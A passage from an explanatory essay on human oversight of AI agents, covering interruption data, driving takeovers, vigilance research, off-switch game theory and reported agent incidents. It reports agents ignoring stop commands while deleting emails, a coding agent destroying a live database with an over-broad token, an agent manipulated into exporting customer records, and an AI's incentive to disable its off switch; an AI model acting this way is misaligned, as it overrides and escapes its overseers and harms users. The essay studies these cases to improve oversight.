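Experience may not be the cause. People who keep using a product for hundreds of sessions probably differ from those who give up after ten. The product also required approval by default at the time, so newcomers started with prompts. But Anthropic found a similar pattern among customers who build their own agents, with people involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, which supports the idea of a change in strategy.

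Many interruptions happen for reasons other than a suspected mistake. In Anthropic's sample, 7% of interruptions came from users who wanted to do the next step themselves. Including users who had enough help or had changed the requirements brings the total to 19%, and this list of reasons isn't exhaustive.

A second source, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), reports a similar interruption rate. Open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs interrupted 4.5% of turns across almost 18,000 coding sessions. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in another 45.7% of turns, so they usually waited for the agent to finish before objecting. The two sources overlap somewhat, because about 69% of the *SWE-chat* data came from Claude Code.

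Researchers who use such logs can easily mistake a false stop for a failure by the agent. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate the success of each session, then read the 50 lowest-rated sessions. One of the two most common problems was that the user had interrupted and ended the session before the agent could deliver anything useful, though some of those agents may have been doing well.

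Better labels would help only a little. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) distinguishes users who correct the agent, reject its work, interrupt it or redirect it, but a user can do any of these by mistake.

### Takeovers by safety drivers

Driving offers a more direct measure, because engineers can simulate what a self-driving car would have done if its safety driver hadn't taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports such simulations for Waymo's cars around Phoenix, Arizona. In 2019, the cars drove 6.1 million miles there with trained drivers at the wheel.

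For each takeover, the engineers gave the car's software the car's position, speed and sensor readings from just before the driver intervened. They simulated the next few seconds and checked whether the car's path crossed anyone else's recorded path. If it did, they also simulated how the other person would have reacted. For example, a car might slow for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the driver might take over to keep up speed. Without the simulated reaction, a replay might show the slowing car being hit from behind, but only because the recorded driver behind had no reason to brake.

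The simulations predicted that 27 more contacts would have happened without a takeover. The cars also had 20 real collisions or minor contacts, including one in September 2020 with nobody at the wheel. Two of the 20 happened after a takeover and would have been moderately worse without it, so the paper counts them as simulated, for a total of 18 actual and 29 simulated events. Of the simulated events, 16 were too mild for any expected injury, and five were severe enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle.

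More than 99.9% of takeovers showed no simulated contact, which implies more than 27,000 takeovers in all. Waymo counted every switch to manual driving, and only "a tiny fraction" were for safety, so the 99.9% figure is not the rate of false stops. The paper doesn't give that fraction. If it was 1%, at least 270 takeovers were for safety, and at most one in ten of those prevented a contact.

The other nine wouldn't all have been false stops either. A driver has good reason to take over when the car is about to pass within inches of a cyclist, even if the simulation shows no contact. Calculating a false-stop rate would require a rule for how close is too close and a record of why each driver took over.

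The simulations also used a single predicted reaction for each road user, whereas real people vary, and Schwall and colleagues describe the results as informative but not definitive. The results come from Waymo's 2019 software and its trained drivers, so they are weak evidence about its later cars. But the method is useful for agents, since software can replay many computer tasks more faithfully than it can replay traffic.

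### How often to check

Checking takes time even when the overseer makes no mistakes. Zhou and colleagues noticed that people usually checked whether the agent's result looked right and, if it didn't, searched the steps from the beginning for the first mistake. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid the rest.

The researchers turned this sequence into a model that chooses when an agent should ask for confirmation. If the user has confirmed everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j, the expected time to complete the task correctly is

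T[i, j] = confirm + P(no mistake) × V(j) + Σ P(first mistake at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + V(m − 1)]

Here V(j) is the shortest expected time from step j to the end, and the sum covers every step m between the two checks. Diagnosis means inspecting each step up to the mistake, and redoing means repeating every step from the mistake to the check. A program works backwards from the end of the task to find the fastest schedule.

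In an example task with two steps, confirming a result takes five seconds, inspecting a step takes five and redoing a step takes 20. The example leaves out the time spent explaining corrections because every mistake needs a correction under either plan.

If each step succeeds 90% of the time, checking a step takes five seconds, plus another 25 seconds to inspect and redo it in the 10% of cases where it fails, for an average of 7.5 seconds. Dividing by 0.9 accounts for the chance that the redone step fails again, which gives 8.3 seconds per step and 16.7 for both steps. Checking only at the end takes 14.4 seconds. If each step succeeds only 80% of the time, checking after both steps takes 25 seconds and checking only at the end takes 26. Extra checks therefore start to save time as the agent becomes less reliable.

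This calculation assumes that the user always judges correctly. If the user also wrongly rejected one good step in ten, then inspected and redid it, checking after both steps would take 33 seconds instead of 25, given steps that succeed 80% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that were shopping, editing images and playing a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, checks during the task reduced the average completion time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. The reduction was about 29% when the agent's mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When it came late, the extra checks made the task take 4.5% longer. Even so, 81% of participants preferred having checks during the task.

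Every run in that comparison contained a mistake. At the success rates the researchers assumed for each step, about a third of runs would contain no mistakes, and extra checks can only slow those runs down. The average time saved in ordinary use would therefore probably be smaller, and would shrink further as agents improved.

Taking over fully also has drawbacks. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) model a penalty for each handover between person and agent, and assume that each mistake temporarily raises the chance of another. In records of coding agents and of agents in a test environment, recent mistakes did help predict further ones. That would make a stop easier to justify soon after a mistake than after a long run without mistakes. But they tested their policy for switching control only in simulations, without human overseers.

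### When it pays to accept a stop

A stop also has to work. Yan recounts an incident in which an agent went on deleting messages from a safety researcher's inbox after the researcher told it to stop. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when an agent would have a reason to accept being stopped. In their model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. The argument for waiting has four premises:

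1. The robot's aim is to do what is best for the human.
2. The robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad for the human.
3. The human allows the action if it would be good and stops the robot if it would be bad.
4. Waiting costs nothing, and a robot that is switched off does neither good nor harm.

If these conditions hold, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because the human allows good actions and stops bad ones. If the robot thinks the human might do either, waiting is strictly better.

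The conclusion depends heavily on the third premise. If U is the value of the action to the human and π(U) is the probability that the human allows it, the gain from waiting is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over what the robot considers possible. Suppose an agent's mailing has a 90% chance of being worth $100 to the wholesaler and a 10% chance of costing $500. Sending it at once is worth $40 on average. Waiting for an overseer who never errs is worth $90, a gain of $50. For an overseer who does err, the formula becomes

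Δ = $50 × catch rate − $90 × false-stop rate

If the overseer decided by coin toss, waiting would be $20 worse than sending the email at once. Waiting is worthwhile only if the catch rate is at least 1.8 times the false-stop rate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

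The gain also depends on how unsure the robot is. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′(U) is how quickly the human becomes more willing to allow the action as its value rises, and P(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. A robot confident in its estimate therefore has less reason to wait for an erratic human. Designers could make the robot less confident, but a robot too unsure of what people want is of little use to them.

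Good judgement may not be enough if the human sees too little. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an AI with only part of the relevant information can have a reason to disable its off switch even when the human is perfectly rational. Similarly, a careful overseer answering a permission prompt might refuse to let an agent email an unfamiliar list that the agent has already checked.

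The first premise is also a strong one, since a real agent can't be assumed to aim at what is best for its user. The formula is still useful without it, because a designer deciding whether to give people a stop button faces the same trade-off between catches and false stops.

One reply is that a wrong stop often costs little and can be reversed. The game treats a stopped action as permanently lost, but the wholesaler can usually send the email later. If a false stop costs $5 for the delay instead of $100, the gain from waiting changes considerably. The table uses the rates that Hossain and colleagues measured for two of their displays.

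| Overseer | Gain if a false stop loses $100 | Gain if a false stop loses $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never errs | $50 | $50 |
| Organised display | $25 | $37 |
| Plain prompt | $15 | $22 |
| Tosses a coin | −$20 | $23 |

When false stops do this little harm, tossing a coin does slightly better than reading the plain prompt, because it stops more of the bad mailings. But this works only if someone later recognises that a stopped mailing was sound and sends it. People therefore still need good judgement, though they may have more time to exercise it.

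If the user can easily undo an action, a missed failure does less harm, so there is less reason to stop the agent. The case for stopping is strongest when an action is hard to undo but easy to postpone, such as sending an email. It is weaker when stopping would leave a database half converted or force the user to restart a long run from the beginning.

When failures are rare, small delays can also add up to more than the damage prevented. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day, and one action in 1,000 would cost $500. An overseer with the organised display's error rates would prevent about $38 of damage a day on average, but would stop about 14 acceptable actions. At $5 each, those stops would cost about $71.

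## Long watches and rare failures

As an agent becomes more reliable, its overseer has to watch more acceptable work for each failure. Researchers in other fields have described three separate reasons people miss failures in this situation. The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection as a person keeps watching for rare events. Complacency is a lack of checking that develops when a machine has been reliable, especially if the person has other work to do. The rare-target effect is the tendency to miss things more often when they seldom appear, even with plenty of time to look.

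Fatigue from a long watch is easy to confuse with the tendency to check a reliable agent less often, but the two need different remedies. A shorter shift may help a tired watcher, for example, but it won't make the user of a reliable agent check it more often.

### Keeping watch

During the Second World War, British radar operators on long flights over the Bay of Biscay looked for the faint blips of German submarines. According to *Workload Transition*, a volume from the US National Academies, the operators were trained and motivated but missed more and more blips as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

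In Mackworth's clock test (1948), people watched a pointer move around a dial in single steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed about one double step in six during the first half-hour of a two-hour watch, and about one in four after that. They also took longer to respond. Shorter watches, breaks and feedback all helped.

Researchers have since found similar declines in people monitoring semi-automated trains, industrial processes, and computer networks for intrusions. But Skinner and Giesbrecht warn that a falling catch rate may reflect a stricter criterion for reporting a problem rather than a reduced ability to detect one.

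It is also unclear how well these results apply to agents. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that signals in vigilance experiments are usually brief, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the viewer moves on. An agent's trace also stays on the screen, so an overseer who looks away for a minute can still read what they missed. But they may read it too late to prevent an action, unless the agent is waiting at a permission prompt.

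The decline Mackworth found is unlikely to appear within a single Claude Code turn, since most last less than a minute. Someone who supervises short turns all afternoon may still tire, but that task differs from staring at a dial.

### Trusting a reliable machine

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people do two flight-related tasks by hand, tracking a target and managing fuel, while an automated system monitored for engine faults. People had to step in when the system missed a fault. Its reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between high and low for others. People with the constant system detected only about a third of its failures, compared with about four-fifths for people with the variable system. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

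When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently with either system. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them because of how they divided their attention. Developers who turn to something else while an agent runs divide their attention in a similar way.

"Complacency" may be too harsh a word for this. Someone who checks one in ten of an agent's runs will catch at most a tenth of its failures, but if failures are rare and easy to repair, checking more often could waste time. A low catch rate shows that the person is a weak safeguard, but to show that they were complacent, a study would also have to establish that the risk justified more checking.

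The experiment is consistent with a more reliable agent being safer, provided it fails rarely enough to make up for its overseer's reduced attention. Suppose an agent fails in 5% of runs and its overseer catches 82% of the failures. About nine failures in every 1,000 runs then go uncaught. If a better agent fails in 1% of runs and its overseer catches only 33% of the failures, about seven go uncaught. But if the better agent fails in 2.5% of runs, the same drop in attention leaves about 17 uncaught. At these catch rates, the failure rate has to fall by a factor of about 3.7 to offset the lost attention.

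### Missing what seldom appears

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search cluttered images somewhat like the ones airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The researchers proposed that people who keep finding nothing learn to give up sooner.

Fleck and Mitroff suspected in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) that people often saw the target but had already pressed the wrong key. They had 20 people look for a tool among toys, clothes, birds and fruit. Half could reverse their last answer by pressing another key during the next image.

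| Images containing a tool | Missed without a correction key | Missed with a correction key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

People with the extra key initially missed 27% of the rarest tools, nearly as many as the other group. They then fixed most of these mistakes without any feedback on which answers were wrong.

The false-stop rate in this experiment is the share of tool-free images in which people reported a tool. Without the correction key, it fell from 0.70% when tools were common to 0.06% when they were rarest. Combined with the miss rates, these figures give a d′ of about 3.7 in both cases, while c rises from 0.6 to 1.4. The calculation is rough because each false-stop rate rests on only six or seven errors, but it suggests that people were just as sensitive when tools were rare and much less ready to report one. That shift is the right response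 to rare targets if both errors are equally bad, but it is dangerous when a miss could mean a bomb on an aircraft or a deleted database.

Other researchers doubt that hasty key presses explain most of the misses. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, people often answer that a rare target is absent without having inspected it. The correction key would not help in those cases. Rarity also doesn't always increase misses. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase for rare lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

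*The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports a much larger effect of rarity in a luggage-screening game, where detection fell steeply as forbidden items became rarer. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 forbidden items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted these only 27% of the time. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

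This result suggests that an overseer's catch rate depends not only on how often the agent fails overall but also on how often each kind of failure occurs. A developer who corrects an agent's code all day may catch wrong file names and still approve its first attempt to send a password to a stranger.

Making people slow down doesn't seem to stop them from missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including enforced delays and searching in pairs. The only one that increased detection of rare targets was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. These bursts also increased false alarms.

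Fleck and Mitroff's result suggests another remedy for permission prompts. An agent could wait a few seconds after approval before it takes an irreversible step, so that an overseer who clicked too quickly could cancel. The delay would help people who recognise the danger a moment late, but not those who never read the command.

### Looking at the danger

Even an overseer who is looking in the right place may not act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports tests of 106 drivers on a track in a car with highly reliable automated driving. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag in the lane. The automation neither braked nor warned the driver. In the two experiments that tested reminders and detailed instructions, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

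*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed recordings of those 76 drivers. The researchers had told them to supervise the car continuously and had given objects in the lane as an example of what it couldn't handle. The obstacle, a soft dummy if it was a car, came fully into view about three seconds before impact. Some of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel. Drivers required to keep their hands on the wheel responded no differently from those who weren't, and crashed at a similar rate.

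Afterwards, 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act. All of them reported high trust that it would deal with the obstacle, though the crash may have affected their answers. Where they had looked earlier also mattered, as about 70% of them had looked little at the road ahead during the previous half-hour.

The wholesaler could make the same mistake by reading that the address search returned 4,000 names and assuming that the agent would filter them. Software that checks whether an overseer is watching the screen would count the wholesaler as attentive. The software could detect the misunderstanding only by asking what the overseer expects the agent to do next.

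### Drivers who stayed alert

A study of ordinary driving reached a more favourable conclusion. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT examined recordings of 18,928 disengagements of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. They identified 8,729 "tricky situations" and judged that the driver had responded in time in every one. According to Rei's summary on the news site Slashdot, *MIT Study*, which gives a slightly lower total, drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% of the situations and reacted promptly in 4.5%. The researchers classed the rest as "other".

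Fridman and colleagues called this "functional vigilance", which includes both noticing danger and choosing when to use the automation. Including that choice is a strength of the study, because drivers on a test track can't decide that a road is too difficult for Autopilot. An agent's user can make a similar choice by doing a risky task themselves.

But the researchers examined only disengagements, so the sample excluded any hazard a driver failed to notice while Autopilot stayed on. The perfect score therefore describes the timing of the drivers' interventions, not how often they caught hazards that required one.

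The recordings contained no crashes, but they covered only about 113,000 miles on Autopilot. Even if crashes happened once every 38,000 miles on average, there would be about a 5% chance of recording none over that distance.

The drivers may also have been unusually careful. In The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, the journalist Edward Niedermeyer pointed out that the study had screened and trained its short-term drivers and recruited many owners through flyers and enthusiasts' forums. Niedermeyer, who disclosed past friction with Fridman, thought such owners would want to make Autopilot look safe. The news site Electrek reported that MIT researchers later used data from the same project and found that drivers paid noticeably less attention when Autopilot was on. Both findings can be true if drivers looked away more often but still took over in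 time in the situations Fridman and colleagues examined.

To explain their result, the MIT researchers suggested that drivers had learned Autopilot's limits by using it, and that they met difficulties too often to trust it completely. Drivers met a tricky situation about every 13 miles on Autopilot, which supports the second explanation. That explanation also fits the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, in which people stayed alert to a system whose performance varied.

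Users of coding agents also get frequent reminders that agents make mistakes. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues collected, developers objected to the agent's work in nearly half of turns. These reminders mostly concern ordinary mistakes and will become less common as agents improve, so they may do little to prepare people for a rare destructive command.

### Skills that go unused

Better automation can, over time, leave the operator less able to help when it fails, a problem Lisanne Bainbridge described in "Ironies of automation" (1983). Automation takes over the routine work, so the operator gets less practice and knows less about the current state of the system. The operator then has to step in only when something unusual happens, which usually demands more skill than the routine work. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023) explains that a person who has been attending to something else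 also has to work out what is going on before they can act.

Evidence that AI has this effect on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for marking suspicious growths. The tool was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before and after its introduction.

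Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before the change (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

AI may not have caused the whole fall. One expert told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived, so a heavier workload might explain the fall. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

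Even if AI did cause the fall, lost skill is only one possible explanation. These doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, so they are unlikely to have lost their skill in three months. They may instead have got used to waiting for the tool to mark growths and searched less actively on days when it was off. That would be closer to complacency, and it might go away if the tool were removed.

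A Norwegian trial supports this interpretation. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped (odds ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A fall as large as the Polish one (odds ratio 0.69) is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

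The two studies measured different things. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors still used it on some days and not others. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. An overseer who uses an agent every day is more like the Polish doctors.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi extend Bainbridge's argument to agents. They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer" because extended use of AI weakens the attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task that good oversight requires. They also argue that current products and workplaces do little to prevent this.

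The paper contains no new experiment. Its evidence about lost abilities includes developers' own accounts of losing concentration and brain recordings of people who wrote essays with AI. The slogan also fails to distinguish overseeing work from no longer doing it. A programmer who delegates all their coding may lose skill whether or not they supervise the agent, and one who regularly codes without help may keep it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi themselves recommend such practice.

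They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions during a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The MIT drivers are some evidence that people adapt, but they had frequent difficulties to learn from, and users of an agent that seldom fails have much less to learn from.

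The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads fluently, agents could learn to write confident summaries that discourage checking. This is plausible, but it is a prediction rather than an observed result.

The paper proposes planting known errors in an agent's work and giving overseers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. Employers could then calculate a catch rate, which they can't do from ordinary usage data. If overseers also received feedback and the errors came often enough, this would resemble the one remedy that improved rare-target search. It might then raise the false-stop rate too, so employers should measure both rates.

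### Evidence from agents

No study has clearly isolated any of the three effects in people supervising agents. The closest evidence for a vigilance decrement comes from Anthropic's experiment, in which testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but habituation or differences between the testers could also explain that.

Complacency has somewhat better support, though the evidence is inconclusive. Code reviewers approved more of agents' changes as they gained experience, and in the silent-defect experiment, alertness seemed to fade soon after a visible failure.

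The approval studies can't show whether rarity itself increases misses, because each used a single base rate. Anthropic's testers, who each saw one dangerous command, caught a much smaller share than the volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues, for whom half of the requests were unsafe. This fits the rare-target effect, but the studies also differed in their tasks, prompts and participants.

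The colonoscopy studies of lost skill measured how well doctors worked without AI, not how well they supervised it. To test for the same effect with agents, researchers would need to measure how well people find an agent's mistakes before and after months of delegating work to one.

Experiments with realistic base rates are difficult because they need so many decisions. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous and a prompt appeared every ten seconds, a participant would work for nearly three hours, on average, to see one dangerous prompt. A more practical experiment could compare rates of one in ten and one in 100, and vary the session length and whether participants have other work to do, to separate the effects of all three.

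## Deciding under time pressure

An overseer who is alert and recognises a failure can still stop the agent too late. The overseer has to notice a change, understand what it means, decide whether to intervene, and act. These steps have to fit between the first visible sign of trouble and the point when the harm becomes unavoidable.

### An agent that acts every five seconds

Suppose the wholesaler's agent completes an action every five seconds. Its address search returns 4,000 names. Over the next 15 seconds it drafts the email, attaches the price list and sends the message. The table compares a wholesaler who is watching the screen, one who looks back at the screen ten seconds late, and one who is watching a faster agent. The times are illustrative assumptions.

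| | Watching | Looking away for 10 seconds | Watching an agent that acts every 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the number | 2 s | 12 s | 2 s |
| Understand that it is far too high | 6 s | 6 s | 6 s |
| Decide to stop | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| Press stop and wait for it to work | 1.5 s | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Total | 11.5 s | 21.5 s | 11.5 s |
| Email goes out after | 15 s | 15 s | 6 s |
| Result | 3.5 s to spare | 6.5 s late | 5.5 s late |

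A better stop button could save at most 1.5 seconds here. The attentive wholesaler spends most of the time working out what the number means.

The agent's speed also determines how many actions before the harm a warning has to appear. An overseer who needs 11.5 seconds must see a sign of trouble at least three actions ahead if each action takes five seconds, and at least six ahead if each takes two. Many failures give no such warning. For example, an overseer may see no sign of a bad deletion until it happens.

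### How long drivers take

The best measurements of these delays come from drivers taking back control of automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in simulators. It defined takeover time as the time from the car's alert, or the start of a critical event, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

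Across 520 sets of results, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over. The averages for individual sets ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had no reason to hurry.

The table shows how much various conditions changed the average when researchers compared them within the same study. An asterisk marks comparisons based on five or fewer studies.

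| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Doing a hands-free visual task, such as reading | +0.29 s |
| An alert instead of no alert | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| An alert with sound instead of a purely visual one* | −1.41 s |

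Drivers who have more time to take over use some of it. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers with three seconds available took over after 1.14 seconds on average, and drivers with seven seconds took over after 3.04. The four extra seconds left them about two more seconds to spare. They may have used the other two seconds well, since drivers with more time check their mirrors first, and some studies found that hurried drivers braked or steered dangerously hard. Similarly, an overseer who takes longer may avoid a false stop.

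Drivers were a second faster at their second takeover, but an overseer who sees a destructive command only once a year gets little practice at stopping one.

These times probably underestimate how long an agent's overseer needs, because the overseer has to read a command or a page of results before knowing whether anything is wrong. The overseer may already have a hand on the mouse, while drivers have to move their hands and feet, which took longer in one experiment than perceiving and understanding the alert.

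Averages also don't show the slowest responses, which cause most of the accidents. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer. An overseer whose average response is fast enough to interrupt an agent in time may therefore still be late in many cases.

### Alerts and silent failures

When a car sounds an alert, the driver knows it is time to act. A permission prompt likewise alerts an agent's overseer, and it also blocks the action until the overseer answers. In a silent failure, the agent continues and the overseer has to notice the problem without an alert.

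The 0.58-second difference in the table is a poor guide to how much harder silent failures are to handle, because takeover time is recorded only for drivers who take over. The averages leave out anyone who never reacted. On the test track described earlier, where the car gave no warning, some of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel. The average takeover time could be short even in an experiment where many drivers crashed.

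Evidence on driving without alerts is also limited, since only 34 of the 520 averages came from such drives, and these tended to involve cars whose drivers were supposed to watch the road anyway. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links alerts to a 64.7% reduction in takeover time, a much larger effect than Zhang and colleagues found.

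An overseer gets an alert only if something detects the failure. If the wholesaler's agent treats 4,000 recipients as normal, it won't raise an alarm. A separate rule that pauses any email to more than 500 people would ask the overseer to decide, but the rule would exist only if someone had anticipated the problem.

### When the agent finishes first

In real incidents, the available time can be very short. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 overlapping types of failure, counting chatbots and voice assistants as agents. In 242 incidents, the system led the task and the person only delegated, approved or observed.

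In 60 incidents, the failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful chance to stop it before it took effect. The system was leading the task in 54 of these. In one, a coding agent was doing a routine job on a company's test system when it deleted the live database and all its backups in about nine seconds. It used an access token that the company had obtained for managing domain names but that also allowed deletions. The attentive wholesaler, who needed 11.5 seconds, would have been too late even if the first sign had appeared at the start.

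In another case, someone got a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records by disguising the request as routine administration. The agent didn't need approval, and the log recorded the export only after the data had left, so the overseer could not have prevented it by reacting faster. A permission prompt would have given the overseer a chance to refuse, but they would still have had to recognise the danger.

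Wang and colleagues also found 42 incidents in which someone recognised a problem but failed to regain control. The system was leading the task in 17 of them. In one incident, the safety researcher's agent kept deleting emails from an inbox while the researcher repeatedly sent stop commands from a phone. The researcher had to get to a computer to end the program, and by then the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. In another, a telecommunications company's agent kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it.

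In these cases, people noticed, understood and decided, but their action didn't work, partly because users often have to give restrictions through the same channel as ordinary instructions. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent may weigh a typed prohibition against its other instructions instead of treating it as a fixed limit. A control that ends the program or withdraws the agent's access doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

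Even that control may not stop everything the agent has started. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that stopping a system at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere. For example, the wholesaler could shut down the agent while a separate email service kept sending messages the agent had already passed to it.

Perez also had two language models classify incidents of AI harm, and they found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents retained. Where a stop had been possible, the usual obstacle for agents was a lack of technical means rather than of legal authority. Neither this figure nor the counts from Wang and colleagues measures how often overseers are too late, because both collections consist of reported failures. A wholesaler who stops a bad email in time is unlikely to appear in either.

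### Deadlines and bad advice

Sometimes an overseer has enough time to respond but not enough to think carefully. Experiments on this problem have mostly tested AI advice, not live agents. Participants receive a recommendation and choose an answer, and the AI takes no action while they decide. The results can show how haste affects people's judgement of an AI's output, but not whether they would stop a running agent in time.

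In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people to solve logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the main experiment, with 316 participants, some people saw a timer with a suggested limit of one minute per puzzle. They could go over the limit, but the timer turned red.

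| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | | |
| Accuracy | 66% | 51% |
| Time per puzzle | 86 s | 44 s |
| **AI advice shown at the start** | | |
| Accuracy | 77% | 74% |
| Second-best or wrong advice accepted | 41% | 59% |
| Time per puzzle | 76 s | 41 s |
| **AI advice shown after a first answer** | | |
| Accuracy | 79% | 76% |
| Second-best or wrong advice accepted | 36% | 44% |
| Time per puzzle | 79 s | 55 s |

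The accuracy score gives half credit for choosing the second-best medicine. When people saw the AI's advice at the start, the timer barely reduced their accuracy, because the AI was usually right and following it saved time. But they rejected 41% of flawed advice with the timer, down from 59% without it. This drop matters more than the accuracy score for an overseer, whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

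The study didn't measure how often people rejected the best advice, so the timer may have made them worse at telling good advice from bad, or only more willing to accept any advice. Half of the flawed recommendations were for second-best medicines, not wrong ones, so accepting them was a milder mistake than approving a destructive command.

In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timer on and off every five minutes. Acceptance of flawed advice shown at the start rose only from 51% to 56% when the timer was on, a difference that could be due to chance. One reason may be that people kept hurrying after the timer disappeared. An overseer who rushes through prompts on a busy morning might likewise keep rushing on a quiet afternoon.

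Experts under time pressure also relied more on AI in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and later with AI advice. Half of the estimates had a time limit. In about 7% of the estimates made with advice, an expert abandoned a correct assessment and followed the AI's wrong advice.

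Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. The 7% is a share of all estimates made with advice, including those where the advice was good, so it doesn't show how often experts accepted bad advice.

Having more time can make people rely more on an AI. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately varied how long people had to form their own answer and how long they had to reconsider it after seeing the AI's. People with more time to reconsider were more likely to follow the AI. The effect of changing the time for the first answer depended on the task.

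Hurried people may keep whatever answer they already have, which would explain both sets of results. In the study by Cao and colleagues, people kept their own answer. When Swaroop and colleagues showed the AI's advice at the start, people often kept the AI's answer. If the same holds for live oversight, haste should lead to more missed failures than false stops, because an agent continues unless the overseer intervenes. None of these experiments tested that prediction.

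### How many agents one person can supervise

Supervising several agents adds another delay, because an agent in trouble may have to wait its turn. Researchers who study robots call the number that one person can operate at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, relate it to neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. The other quantity is interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to get the robot working well again. The basic formula is

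fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

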